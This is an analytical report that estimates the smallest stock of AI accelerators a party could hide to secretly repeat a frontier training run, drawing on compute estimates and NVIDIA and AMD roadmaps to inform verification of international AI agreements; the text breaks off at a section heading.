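# Accelerator roadmaps to 2030 and the smallest chip stock that could secretly repeat a frontier training run

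## What is being estimated, and the formula behind it

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the work of training and running AI models. Developers train their largest models by running thousands of accelerators together for weeks or months. Only a few companies can make these chips, and inspectors can count them, so several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by controlling accelerators. The strength of any such agreement depends in part on the minimum stock, which is the smallest number of accelerators of a given generation that could complete a stated training run within a stated time. A party that hid this many chips from inspectors could carry out the run in secret. Accelerators get faster every year, so the minimum stock for any fixed run shrinks, and an inventory accurate enough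 to rule out a secret run in 2026 may not be accurate enough in 2030.

### Why undeclared chips matter

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty of this kind. The treaty would ban training runs above a fixed number of arithmetic operations. It would also require every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used NVIDIA accelerator) to sit in a declared facility, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing. Inspectors cannot check undeclared chips this way, and the paper lists secret projects on such chips as a significant challenge for the treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) likewise divides verification into two tasks, confirming that declared uses of chips follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared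 uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones.

No inventory of millions of chips will be exact, so the designers of an agreement need to know how large an error they can tolerate. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 300,000 chips for a month. If an inventory misses 50,000 chips, a cheater using them would have far too few to finish the run in a month. Once chips are ten times faster, the same run needs only 30,000, so 50,000 missing chips of the new kind would be more than enough.

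In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) build their analysis around a compute threshold, the amount of computing at which a violation becomes possible. They point out that a given threshold gets harder to enforce each year because hardware progress lets the same amount of computing fit into smaller facilities. A training run of fixed size therefore needs fewer chips over time. The newest run still needs more chips than the last one did, because the computation behind new models is growing so quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models and hardware, finds that it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

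Agreements and laws use the amount of computation as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are harder to measure. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue that training computation correlates with capabilities and that a developer can estimate it before a run begins. They also warn that the correlation keeps weakening as developers learn to get the same capability from less computation. The minimum stock estimated here is the stock needed to repeat a run, meaning to perform the same number of operations again, which is different from reaching the same capability.

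### Operations, speeds and number formats

A training run is any computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Researchers measure a run's size in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. Accelerators usually multiply and add in one step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, counts that step as two FLOP, as chipmakers do when they state chip speeds.

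FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures how fast it is done. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate would forbid both training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP (a 1 followed by 27 zeros) and clusters faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A cluster running continuously at that speed limit, with no wasted computation, would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

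An accelerator can do more operations per second when it uses fewer bits for each number, but the numbers are less precise. BF16 and FP16 are 16-bit formats, FP8 uses 8 bits and FP4 uses 4. Switching to smaller formats can account for much of the apparent progress in chips. According to NVIDIA, each of the H100's processing blocks is twice as fast as the previous generation's in the same format, and four times as fast when the H100 uses FP8 and the older chip uses a 16-bit format.

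The next term, dense peak, is a chip's maximum speed without sparsity, a technique in which the hardware skips numbers that the developer has set to zero in a regular pattern. Makers often advertise the speed with sparsity instead. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 3,958 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 and 1,979 trillion in the 16-bit formats, with a footnote that both assume sparsity and that the chip reaches half of each without it. The dense peak is therefore 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 and about 989 trillion in 16 bits. Because 1,979 trillion is both the dense FP8 speed and the sparse 16-bit speed, confusing the two causes an error of a factor of two. The datasheet also covers a plug-in card that shares the H100 name but has an FP8 dense peak of only 1,513 trillion FLOP/s. As a unit of measurement, "H100" means the faster version, which NVIDIA labels SXM.

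No real run reaches the dense peak, because chips sit idle while they receive data from memory or results from other chips, and while engineers replace broken parts. Utilisation is the useful training FLOP/s, averaged over the whole run including stoppages, divided by the dense peak for the number format used. Epoch AI's guide gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

Makers now put several pieces of silicon, called dies, into a single package, and "chip" here means the package. To compare chips of very different power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's 1,979 trillion per second. Scher and colleagues instead use the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s to define the unit. The two definitions agree for any chip that is twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, and differ for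 other chips. The rest of this report uses the 8-bit definition.

### The formula

The work that a group of chips completes is the number of chips, times the dense peak of each, times utilisation, times the length of the run. Solving for the number of chips gives

N = C / (P × U × T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Reference input |
|---|---|---|
| N | minimum stock, in packages | (the result) |
| C | total size of the run, in FLOP | depends on the run |
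| P | dense peak of one package, in FLOP/s | FP8 figure for the chip in question |
| U | utilisation | 35% |
| T | length of the run, in seconds | 30 days = 2,592,000 seconds |

Analysts have long used the same relation in reverse, to estimate the size of published training runs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended it when the hardware and training time are known, with a utilisation of 30% for language models. The European Commission (2025) includes a hardware-based approach in the training compute annex to its guidelines for general-purpose AI models. Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, a 2020 model that OpenAI reported took about 2,500 chip-days on V100s, an older NVIDIA accelerator. With a 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the run comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

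The same example shows how the required stock of chips shrinks. Training ImageGPT in 30 days would have taken 83 V100s. At the same utilisation and still in 16 bits, it would take 11 H100s. With the reference inputs, which also switch to FP8, it would take five.

Scher and colleagues use the relation to calculate how quickly 16 H100s, the largest group that a party to their own treaty could leave unmonitored, would reach its compute thresholds. They assume FP8 and 50% utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic". The chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the prohibition begins. At 35% utilisation, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take almost three years.

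The choice of reference inputs affects the estimated chip stock. Allowing only 30 days for the run assumes a party in a hurry, which raises the estimate. A utilisation of 35%, in the lower half of Epoch AI's range, also raises it. Using FP8 lowers it, since a 16-bit run on H100s would take twice as many chips. It also means counting a run as a repeat if it performs the same number of operations as the original, even at lower precision. If the original developer trained in 16 bits, whoever attempts the repeat in FP8 must have the skill to make the model learn equally well.

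The target run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a public estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. The calculation below assumes H100s.

1. One H100 has a dense peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation it does 6.93 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP each second.
2. Over 2,592,000 seconds, that chip completes about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.
3. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by the unrounded result of the second step gives 278,500, or about 280,000 H100s.

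The second step converts any limit in FLOP into the number of H100s needed to reach it in a month. The four proposals with outright prohibitions in Koopmanschap and Barten's table set limits of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP. A party could cross the lowest limit in 30 days with about 560 H100s, and the highest with about 560,000. The choice of limit therefore changes the minimum stock by up to a factor of a thousand, even before accounting for future chips.

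### Time and the stock

A stock figure means very little without a stated time, because N and T are inversely proportional in the formula, so doubling the time halves the stock. The worked case requires 280,000 H100s, but a 60-day run would require 140,000 and a full-year run about 23,000.

How much time a party has depends mostly on how long it can expect to go unnoticed and whether a model that arrives a year late is still worth the risk, rather than on technical factors. An agreement that cuts a violator's time by a given proportion gains as much as one that removes the same proportion of its chips.

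The trade-off between chips and time is less exact at the extremes because it assumes that utilisation stays the same whatever the number of chips. Very large groups of chips tend to lose more time to communication and breakdowns, so finishing in 15 days would take somewhat more than twice as many chips as finishing in 30.

### Packages and H100-equivalents

Faster chips reduce the number of packages that a run needs, but they don't change the requirement in H100-equivalents, which depends only on the size of the run, its duration, the utilisation and the fixed speed of an H100. The table shows the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run on three accelerators, using the reference inputs. The relative speeds and the power per chip come from Epoch AI's documentation. The GB200 row counts the newer processors that NVIDIA sells in its GB200 servers, and Trainium2 is Amazon's design.

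| Accelerator | Speed relative to an H100 | Packages | H100-equivalents | Power of the computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 280,000 | 280,000 | 400 MW |
| GB200 | 2.53 | 110,000 | 280,000 | 230 MW |
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | 420,000 | 280,000 | 370 MW |

Customs officers and inspectors count packages, which have serial numbers and travel in crates. Analysts who estimate the world's total supply mostly use H100-equivalents, because they need a common unit to add up a mixed fleet. Counts in the two units can't be compared directly. Someone who compares the 110,000 GB200 packages in the table with a suspected hidden stock of 110,000 H100-equivalents will conclude that the stock is just large enough for the run, when it could do only two-fifths of the run in the time allowed. The error grows with every generation of chips, so a 2030 figure given without its unit could be off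 by a large factor.

Projects with the same number of H100-equivalents can also differ in physical size. In the table, the GB200 stock draws just over half the power of the H100 stock for the same work, and power draw is one of the signs outsiders might use to find a hidden site.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for memory. Omitting total capacity hardly matters, because 280,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each hold about 22 million gigabytes, while the parameters of a trillion-parameter model take up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes each. Memory speed matters more. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so to stay at its FP8 peak it must perform about 590 operations for every byte it reads. When the work requires fewer, the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time, and the formula accounts for that loss only through U. If makers raise arithmetic speed faster than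 memory speed, a constant 35% will be too high for later chips. Scher and colleagues judge that memory and similar features matter less overall than operations per second, though their draft limits the total memory of an unmonitored group of chips.

The formula also leaves out networking. It gives the same answer whether 280,000 chips are in one hall or spread across many buildings, although chips in training must constantly exchange results. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres. They expect progress in distributed training to make such arrangements workable, and they note that a 30% cost penalty would not deter a state. If that penalty consisted entirely of extra chips, the worked case would require about 360,000 chips instead of 280,000.

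Failed attempts and preliminary experiments affect C instead. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the usual measure of training computation as covering the final version of the system, so it excludes abandoned runs and the smaller trials that settled the model's design. A secret project that used as much computation on trials and failures as on the run itself would need 560,000 H100s for 30 days, or 280,000 for 60. A party that repeats a known run can probably skip many of the original experiments if it knows the details of how the first developer did it. Otherwise, it would have to work out much of the method itself, using the same hidden chips.

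## How much computation today's frontier run takes

Outsiders know less about C, the size of the run, than about any other input to the formula. NVIDIA publishes the speed of its chips, but the companies that train the largest models rarely publish how much computation they used. The minimum stock is proportional to C, so an analyst who overestimates C by a factor of three will overestimate the number of chips by the same factor.

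### Estimating a run from outside

One method is to count the operations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two FLOP. During training it must also work out how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. The total is therefore about six FLOP per parameter per token:

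C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, Epoch AI counts only the parameters in the active part.

The other method estimates computation from the hardware, using the minimum-stock formula in reverse, as in the ImageGPT example. According to the essay *Slowdown After 2028*, xAI pretrained its Grok 3 model in 2024 on about 100,000 H100s. If the run lasted 90 days and used a 16-bit format at 40% utilisation, the middle of Epoch AI's typical range, it took 100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds, or 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is close to the essay's estimate of 3 × 10²⁶.

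Counting operations leaves little room for error when the developer has published the model's parameter and token counts. The factor of six is an approximation that ignores some of the extra work long texts require, but it is a good one for most large language models. The hardware method needs more guesses. With the same 100,000 chips and 90 days, the estimate for Grok 3 is 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP if xAI trained in 16 bits at 30% utilisation, and 7.7 × 10²⁶ if it trained in FP8 at 50%. These estimates differ by more than a factor of three, even if the chip count and the duration are exactly right. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations, but it often can't for closed models, because their developers usually keep the parameter and token counts secret.

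When the hardware is secret too, analysts can estimate training computation from test scores. Epoch AI fits a curve to the scores of models whose training computation is known, then uses it to estimate another model's computation from its scores. Its researchers tested the method by leaving out one known model at a time and estimating its computation from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI does not use it for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the extra computation used for each answer also raises their scores.

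### Estimates for the largest known runs

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some of the largest runs with a public figure, along with Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 for comparison.

| Model | Training FLOP | Basis of the estimate | Epoch AI's view of its reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and duration | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens | High-precision |
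| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Not stated | Low-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with related models | Speculative |
| Grok 3 (xAI, 2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, duration and company statements | High-precision |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Scaling up from Grok 3 | "Significant uncertainty" |

These labels cover wide margins of error. Epoch AI's database sorts estimates into three classes, whose 90% confidence intervals extend by a factor of 3, 10 or about 31 in each direction. Epoch AI's guide gives GPT-4 as an example of the widest class, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. The list behind the table uses its own labels and puts GPT-4 in the middle one. If "high-precision" corresponds to a factor of 3, xAI could have used anywhere from 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Grok 3.

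Informed estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4.5 differ by almost a factor of five. The list gives it three times the computation of GPT-4, which is probably too low. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, puts its pretraining at ten times GPT-4's, which would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and *Slowdown After 2028* puts it at about 3 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the pretraining cost at roughly $200 million, which would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at Epoch AI's estimated price per operation for Grok 4.

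Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4. The estimate is based on what was known about Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. It relies largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague". Epoch AI also estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, but both figures depend on the chip-hour estimate and so cannot confirm it.

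Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the chip-hours gives an average of 5.6 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip. That is 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak, which is above the typical range, or 29% of its FP8 peak, which is just below that range. The run could have been partly in FP8, or the FLOP or chip-hour estimate could be wrong. Based on the chip-hours, a 30-day repeat would take about 340,000 H100s, compared with 280,000 based on the FLOP estimate.

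The compute estimate for Grok 4 is less than 10% higher than the one for Grok 3, a gap too small to establish which run was larger. The difference hardly matters for choosing a target, since both estimates round to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It matters more that the true figure for each could be higher or lower by a factor of two or three.

### A guess at a late-2026 run

In September 2026, fourteen months after xAI released Grok 4, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Larger runs may well have taken place, but by October apparently no developer or research group had published an estimate of the training computation for any closed frontier model released that year. Willison (2026) quotes a May 2026 filing in which SpaceX, which now owns Grok, reported that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus 2 data centre. The quoted passage gives no figure for the computation.

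A target for late 2026 therefore has to be extrapolated. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training computation for frontier language models at 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4- to 6-fold. At 5-fold a year, the size of a run grows 9.8-fold over the 17 months from July 2025 to December 2026. Starting from Grok 4, that gives 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 5 × 10²⁷. Growth of 4-fold a year would give 3.6 × 10²⁷, and 6-fold would give 6.3 × 10²⁷.

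Earlier growth estimates have needed large corrections. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI used only about 15 models to estimate that training computation was doubling every 3.4 months. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) used more than 120 models and found a doubling time closer to six months. If training computation grew from Grok 4's level at the 2018 rate, a late-2026 run would use 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, three times the extrapolated target.

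GPT-5 is a more recent reason for doubt. OpenAI had increased training computation about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model, but Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5. Developers had found new ways to improve models after pretraining that brought larger gains for the money than more pretraining did. Applying these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release a model soon, so it applied them to a smaller model.

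In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its computation, according to Epoch AI, even though the largest runs kept growing 5-fold a year. The target of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP is based on the trend in the largest runs, which didn't always produce the best models. A party that wanted to repeat the run behind the best model of late 2026 might therefore need much less.

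Epoch AI expected the slowdown to be temporary. It argued that computation for the newer methods was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total for long, and that developers would then have to increase their total computation again. It also noted that developers had kept building data centres while their training runs grew slowly, so they had spare computing power for a much larger run.

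The hardware for a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP existed in 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site held 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August. At 35% utilisation in FP8, all of them would finish such a run in about 75 days, though SpaceX shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre of December 2025 could do just over 20 runs the size of GPT-4 in a month. That is a little over 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit formats, so a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken about a year there, or half that in FP8.

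Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that about half of its computing that year went to research and training. Half of that fleet would need a little over three months to perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, during which OpenAI would have had to stop nearly all its other research. A run of this size was possible by late 2026, but no public evidence shows that anyone completed one.

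### What counts as part of the run

Developers build a model in stages, and an estimate of the computation used can vary greatly depending on which stages it includes. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training then shapes it into a useful product, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

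Epoch AI reports that until recently, most language models took 100 times more computation in pretraining than in post-training, so post-training barely affected the total. That began to change around September 2024 with the techniques behind reasoning models. Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers could increase this part of training 10-fold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pretraining is as large as pretraining after eight months, and leaving it out would miss half of the run's computation. A party repeating a modern run needs reinforcement learning to get the same model, so C should include it.

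Synthetic data is harder to account for. Developers often train a model on text that another model has written, and Epoch AI asks whether the computation behind the first model should count towards the second. The computation used to write the text is easier to estimate. Writing a token takes one forward pass, or about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes six. If a model of the same size wrote all the training text, the writing would add a third to the training computation. A model ten times larger would add more than three times the training computation, and writing any text that the developer threw away would add more. A party that already had the data, or could get it from a model running openly on declared chips, would not need to do this computation on its hidden chips.

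Experiments and failed runs make up the largest part of development. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that, before the final run, companies test ideas at different scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a minority of research and development computing at all three companies it could examine: OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their spending while preparing to go public.

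Epoch AI estimates, from press reports, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The $200 million for pretraining GPT-4.5 would be 4% of that. This comparison exaggerates the overhead of a single model, because the $5 billion also covered OpenAI's other models and research that might only be useful years later. The total rose to about $9 billion in 2025, even though the final run for GPT-5, released that year, was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's.

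Anthropic's figures are less detailed. Epoch AI cites press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models, against total expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025. That would pay for eight runs at the estimated cost of Grok 4, but the reports don't separate spending on final runs from spending on experiments.

It is unclear how many of these experiments a party repeating a known run could skip. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they can copy ideas from the leading companies. But both were building new models, so their spending may overstate what a repeat would need.

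*Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* notes that developers rarely report computation outside the final training run, so the published and extrapolated targets cover only that run. Both targets are therefore lower limits on the computation a secret project would need, unless it had the complete recipe and made no serious mistakes.

### Fixed and moving targets

A frontier run in 2026 will be ordinary by 2030 if development continues. The first model to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimates, was Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected from the trends at the time that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The minimum chip stock in 2030 therefore depends on whether the party wants to repeat a run from 2025 or 2026, or to match the largest run of 2030.

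A fixed target suits an agreement that stops large training runs everywhere, because the largest run completed before the agreement took effect would stay the largest, and the concern would be that someone secretly repeats or exceeds it. A numerical limit such as 10²⁷ FLOP is also a fixed target. If the agreement instead lets declared projects keep growing under inspection, a moving target fits better, because a secret project might try to keep up with them.

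The table below projects Grok 4's estimated training compute to December 2030 at three growth rates and compares the results with the fixed targets. The projections quickly diverge from those targets.

| Target in December 2030 | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, published | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Fixed, extrapolated | 5 × 10²⁷ | 10 |
| Moving, 2.5-fold growth a year | 7 × 10²⁸ | 140 |
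| Moving, 3.6-fold growth a year | 5 × 10²⁹ | 1,000 |
| Moving, 5-fold growth a year | 3 × 10³⁰ | 6,000 |

The highest rate, 5-fold a year, continues the trend since 2020. Part of that growth came from longer training runs, whose length Epoch AI finds has been increasing 1.4-fold a year. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop lengthening, growth would fall from 5-fold to 3.6-fold a year unless developers add chips faster.

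The lowest growth rate is for the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which Epoch AI puts at 2.5-fold a year. If training runs grow faster than the supply of chips, each record-setting run uses a larger share of the world's computing power, which can't continue indefinitely. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than it does now.

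Projections based on physical limits cover much the same range. Epoch AI estimated that chip supply would allow runs of between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030, and that the available data would allow between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³². Berg and Ho (2025) calculate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that a US national project could carry out a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP sooner, by the end of 2027, if it pooled private computing power and spent about the same share of national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak. They do not predict that this will happen, and they point out that preliminary experiments could delay such a run.

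Even at the slowest of the three growth rates, the largest run of 2030 would be 14 times the extrapolated target. A secret project trying to match that run would lose much or all of the advantage from faster chips, because the run would need so much more computation. A project repeating a run from 2025 or 2026 would keep the whole advantage.

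## Reading the announced roadmaps of Nvidia, AMD and others

The dense peak P is the input to the formula that changes most predictably with each generation of accelerators. Chipmakers publish it in datasheets and on product pages for most of the chips they sell. Their roadmaps for later chips may give only a name, a year and the speed of a whole rack (a cabinet of linked servers). By late 2026, the public roadmaps of NVIDIA and AMD ran to 2028.

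The table lists dense peaks per package in petaFLOP/s. One petaFLOP/s is 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, so the H100's FP8 peak is 1.98 petaFLOP/s. Most entries come from the makers' documents, converted as explained below. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Package | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Maximum power (W) | Announced for | Reached customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 80 | 700 | 2022 | 2022 |
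| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | 2.25–2.5 | 4.5–5 | 9–10 | 180–192 | 1,200 | 2024 | 2024 |
| NVIDIA B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2.25–2.5 | 4.5–5 | 13.5–15 | 288 | 1,400 | 2025 | 2025 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 1,800 | Second half of 2026 | By August 2026 |
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra, as announced | – | 35 | – | 1,000 | – | 2027 | – |
| NVIDIA Feynman | – | – | – | – | – | 2028 | – |
| AMD MI355X | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 288 | 1,400 | 2025 | 2025 |
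| AMD MI455X | about 5 | 20 | 40 | 432 | – | Second half of 2026 | Due by end of September 2026 |
| AMD MI500 | – | – | – | – | – | 2027 | – |

The two Blackwell chips have ranges because NVIDIA sells them both on boards of eight and in racks of 72, and runs them 11% faster in the racks. The rack version's 5 petaFLOP/s in FP8 agrees with Epoch AI's rating of the GB200 at 2.53 H100s.

Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in FP8 but only 1.6 times as fast in BF16. One Rubin package therefore counts as 8.8 H100s by the 8-bit definition of an H100-equivalent, but only 4 by the 16-bit definition that Scher and colleagues use. NVIDIA is working on a Japanese national project with 27,500 Rubin packages, which come to 243,000 H100-equivalents by the 8-bit definition and 111,000 by the 16-bit one. The choice of format also matters more than it used to, because training in 16 bits instead of FP8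 doubles the number of H100s a run needs but more than quadruples the number of Rubins.

Replacing a stock of H100s with Rubins that do the same FP8 work would take about a ninth as many packages but more than a quarter of the power, because Rubin does 3.4 times as much FP8 work per watt. This uses the table's figure of 1,800 W per Rubin, which NVIDIA assumed when comparing a four-chip version of Rubin with older hardware. Rubins in other systems may draw more or less. According to NVIDIA's product page, a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 Rubins, or 2,500 W per package including the rest of the site.

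Memory speed is also growing more slowly than compute. To run at its peak rate, an H100 must do 590 FP8 operations for each byte it reads from memory. That figure rises to 625 for a rack-version Blackwell, about 860 for an MI455X and about 910 for a Rubin.

Google and Amazon also design accelerators, largely for their own data centres. Epoch AI counts Amazon's Trainium2 as 0.66 of an H100, which implies about 1.3 petaFLOP/s at 8-bit precision, less than a third of a B200's throughput.

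### From racks to packages

NVIDIA and AMD now present their fastest chips mainly as parts of a rack, and the speed they advertise is usually for the whole rack. Dividing that speed by the number of packages gives P, but the number in a rack's name is not always the number of packages. NVIDIA at first called its Rubin rack NVL144, counting the 144 dies in 72 two-die packages. Lockwood notes that NVIDIA was calling it NVL72 by the CES trade show in January 2026. He lists its FP8 speed under the older name as 1.2 exaFLOP/s, or 1,200 petaFLOP/s.

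Dividing the Rubin rack's 1,200 petaFLOP/s by the 144 in its name gives 8.3 petaFLOP/s, the speed of one die. Dividing by 72 gives 16.7 petaFLOP/s, the speed of one package. NVIDIA's product page now lists 1,260 petaFLOP/s for the rack and 17.5 for each package, so 72 is the right divisor for packages. An analyst who mistook 8.3 for the speed of a package would conclude that a run needs twice as many packages as it does.

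A larger error is possible with Rubin Ultra, because NVIDIA named the system NVL576 after its dies rather than its packages. NVIDIA announced it in 2025 in a new rack called Kyber, with 144 packages of four dies each and a stated FP8 speed of 5 exaFLOP/s. That is 34.7 petaFLOP/s per package. Dividing by 576 instead gives the speed per die, 8.7 petaFLOP/s, and mistaking this for the speed per package would make Rubin Ultra seem half as fast as the chip it follows.

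NVIDIA has since reused both numbers. By its GTC conference in March 2026, it was calling the Kyber rack NVL144. NVL576 is now the name of a system that joins eight racks through optical links, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*.

| Name | System | Packages |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144, in 2025 | One Rubin rack | 72 |
| NVL72, in 2026 | The same Rubin rack | 72 |
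| NVL576, in 2025 | One Kyber rack of Rubin Ultra | 144 |
| NVL144, in 2026 | The same Kyber rack | 144 |
| NVL576, in 2026 | Eight linked racks | 576 |

The specification tables on product pages usually state the configuration, such as "72 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs", which is safer to rely on than the product name. AMD makes the conversion easier. Its Helios rack holds 72 MI455X packages and reaches 1.4 exaFLOP/s in FP8, or 19.4 petaFLOP/s per package. AMD lists a single package at 20 petaFLOP/s, a difference explained by rounding.

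Rubin Ultra's whole gain in speed per package over Rubin comes from doubling the number of dies. By the same division, each of Rubin's two dies does about 8.75 petaFLOP/s in FP8, and each of the four dies announced for Rubin Ultra does about 8.7.

### Figures with and without sparsity

Published speeds for AMD's MI355X differ by a factor of two. The Tom's Hardware article *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs* lists 10.1 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 20.1 in FP4. AMD's datasheet has two columns of speeds under a heading that mentions sparsity. The first column lists 5.03 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 10.07 in FP4, and the second lists exactly double those speeds.

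The first column must hold the dense peaks, because the sparse BF16 figure in an AMD brochure matches the second. The brochure lists 40.3 petaFLOP/s in BF16 "with structured sparsity" for a server with eight MI355X packages, or 5.03 each. It also lists 80.5 petaFLOP/s in FP4 for the eight packages, about 10 each, which is half the figure in the Tom's Hardware table. The MI355X therefore has a dense FP8 peak of 5.0 petaFLOP/s, the same as a Blackwell in a rack. Using the sparse figure of 10.1 would halve the estimated stock.

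NVIDIA includes sparsity in some of its published figures but not in others. Its page for the Blackwell Ultra rack lists 720 petaFLOP/s in FP8 with sparsity, while its page for the Rubin rack lists 1,260 and labels it dense. Comparing these figures directly makes the Rubin rack appear 1.75 times as fast. Halving the Blackwell Ultra figure to 360 gives the true ratio of 3.5. Halving every NVIDIA figure would lead to the opposite mistake, rating a Rubin package at 8.75 petaFLOP/s, half its dense throughput.

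Halving the sparse figure doesn't always give the dense peak for Blackwell Ultra either. In FP4, the chip reaches 20 petaFLOP/s with sparsity and 15 without, so the dense peak is three-quarters of the sparse one. NVIDIA's page for its eight-chip boards lists the sparse FP4 figure first, while its technical article on Blackwell Ultra lists the dense figure first.

The MI455X figures are probably dense. AMD's product page doesn't label them as dense or sparse, but its footnotes compare them with NVIDIA's dense FP4 speed, which would be meaningless if AMD's figures assumed sparsity. The same page also allows an estimate of the BF16 speed. AMD claims an advantage of up to 26% over Rubin in AI performance, but its lead in FP8 and FP4 is only about 14%. If the 26% refers to 16-bit formats, the MI455X does about 5 petaFLOP/s in BF16. This inference is less reliable than a datasheet figure.

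### Inference figures and training figures

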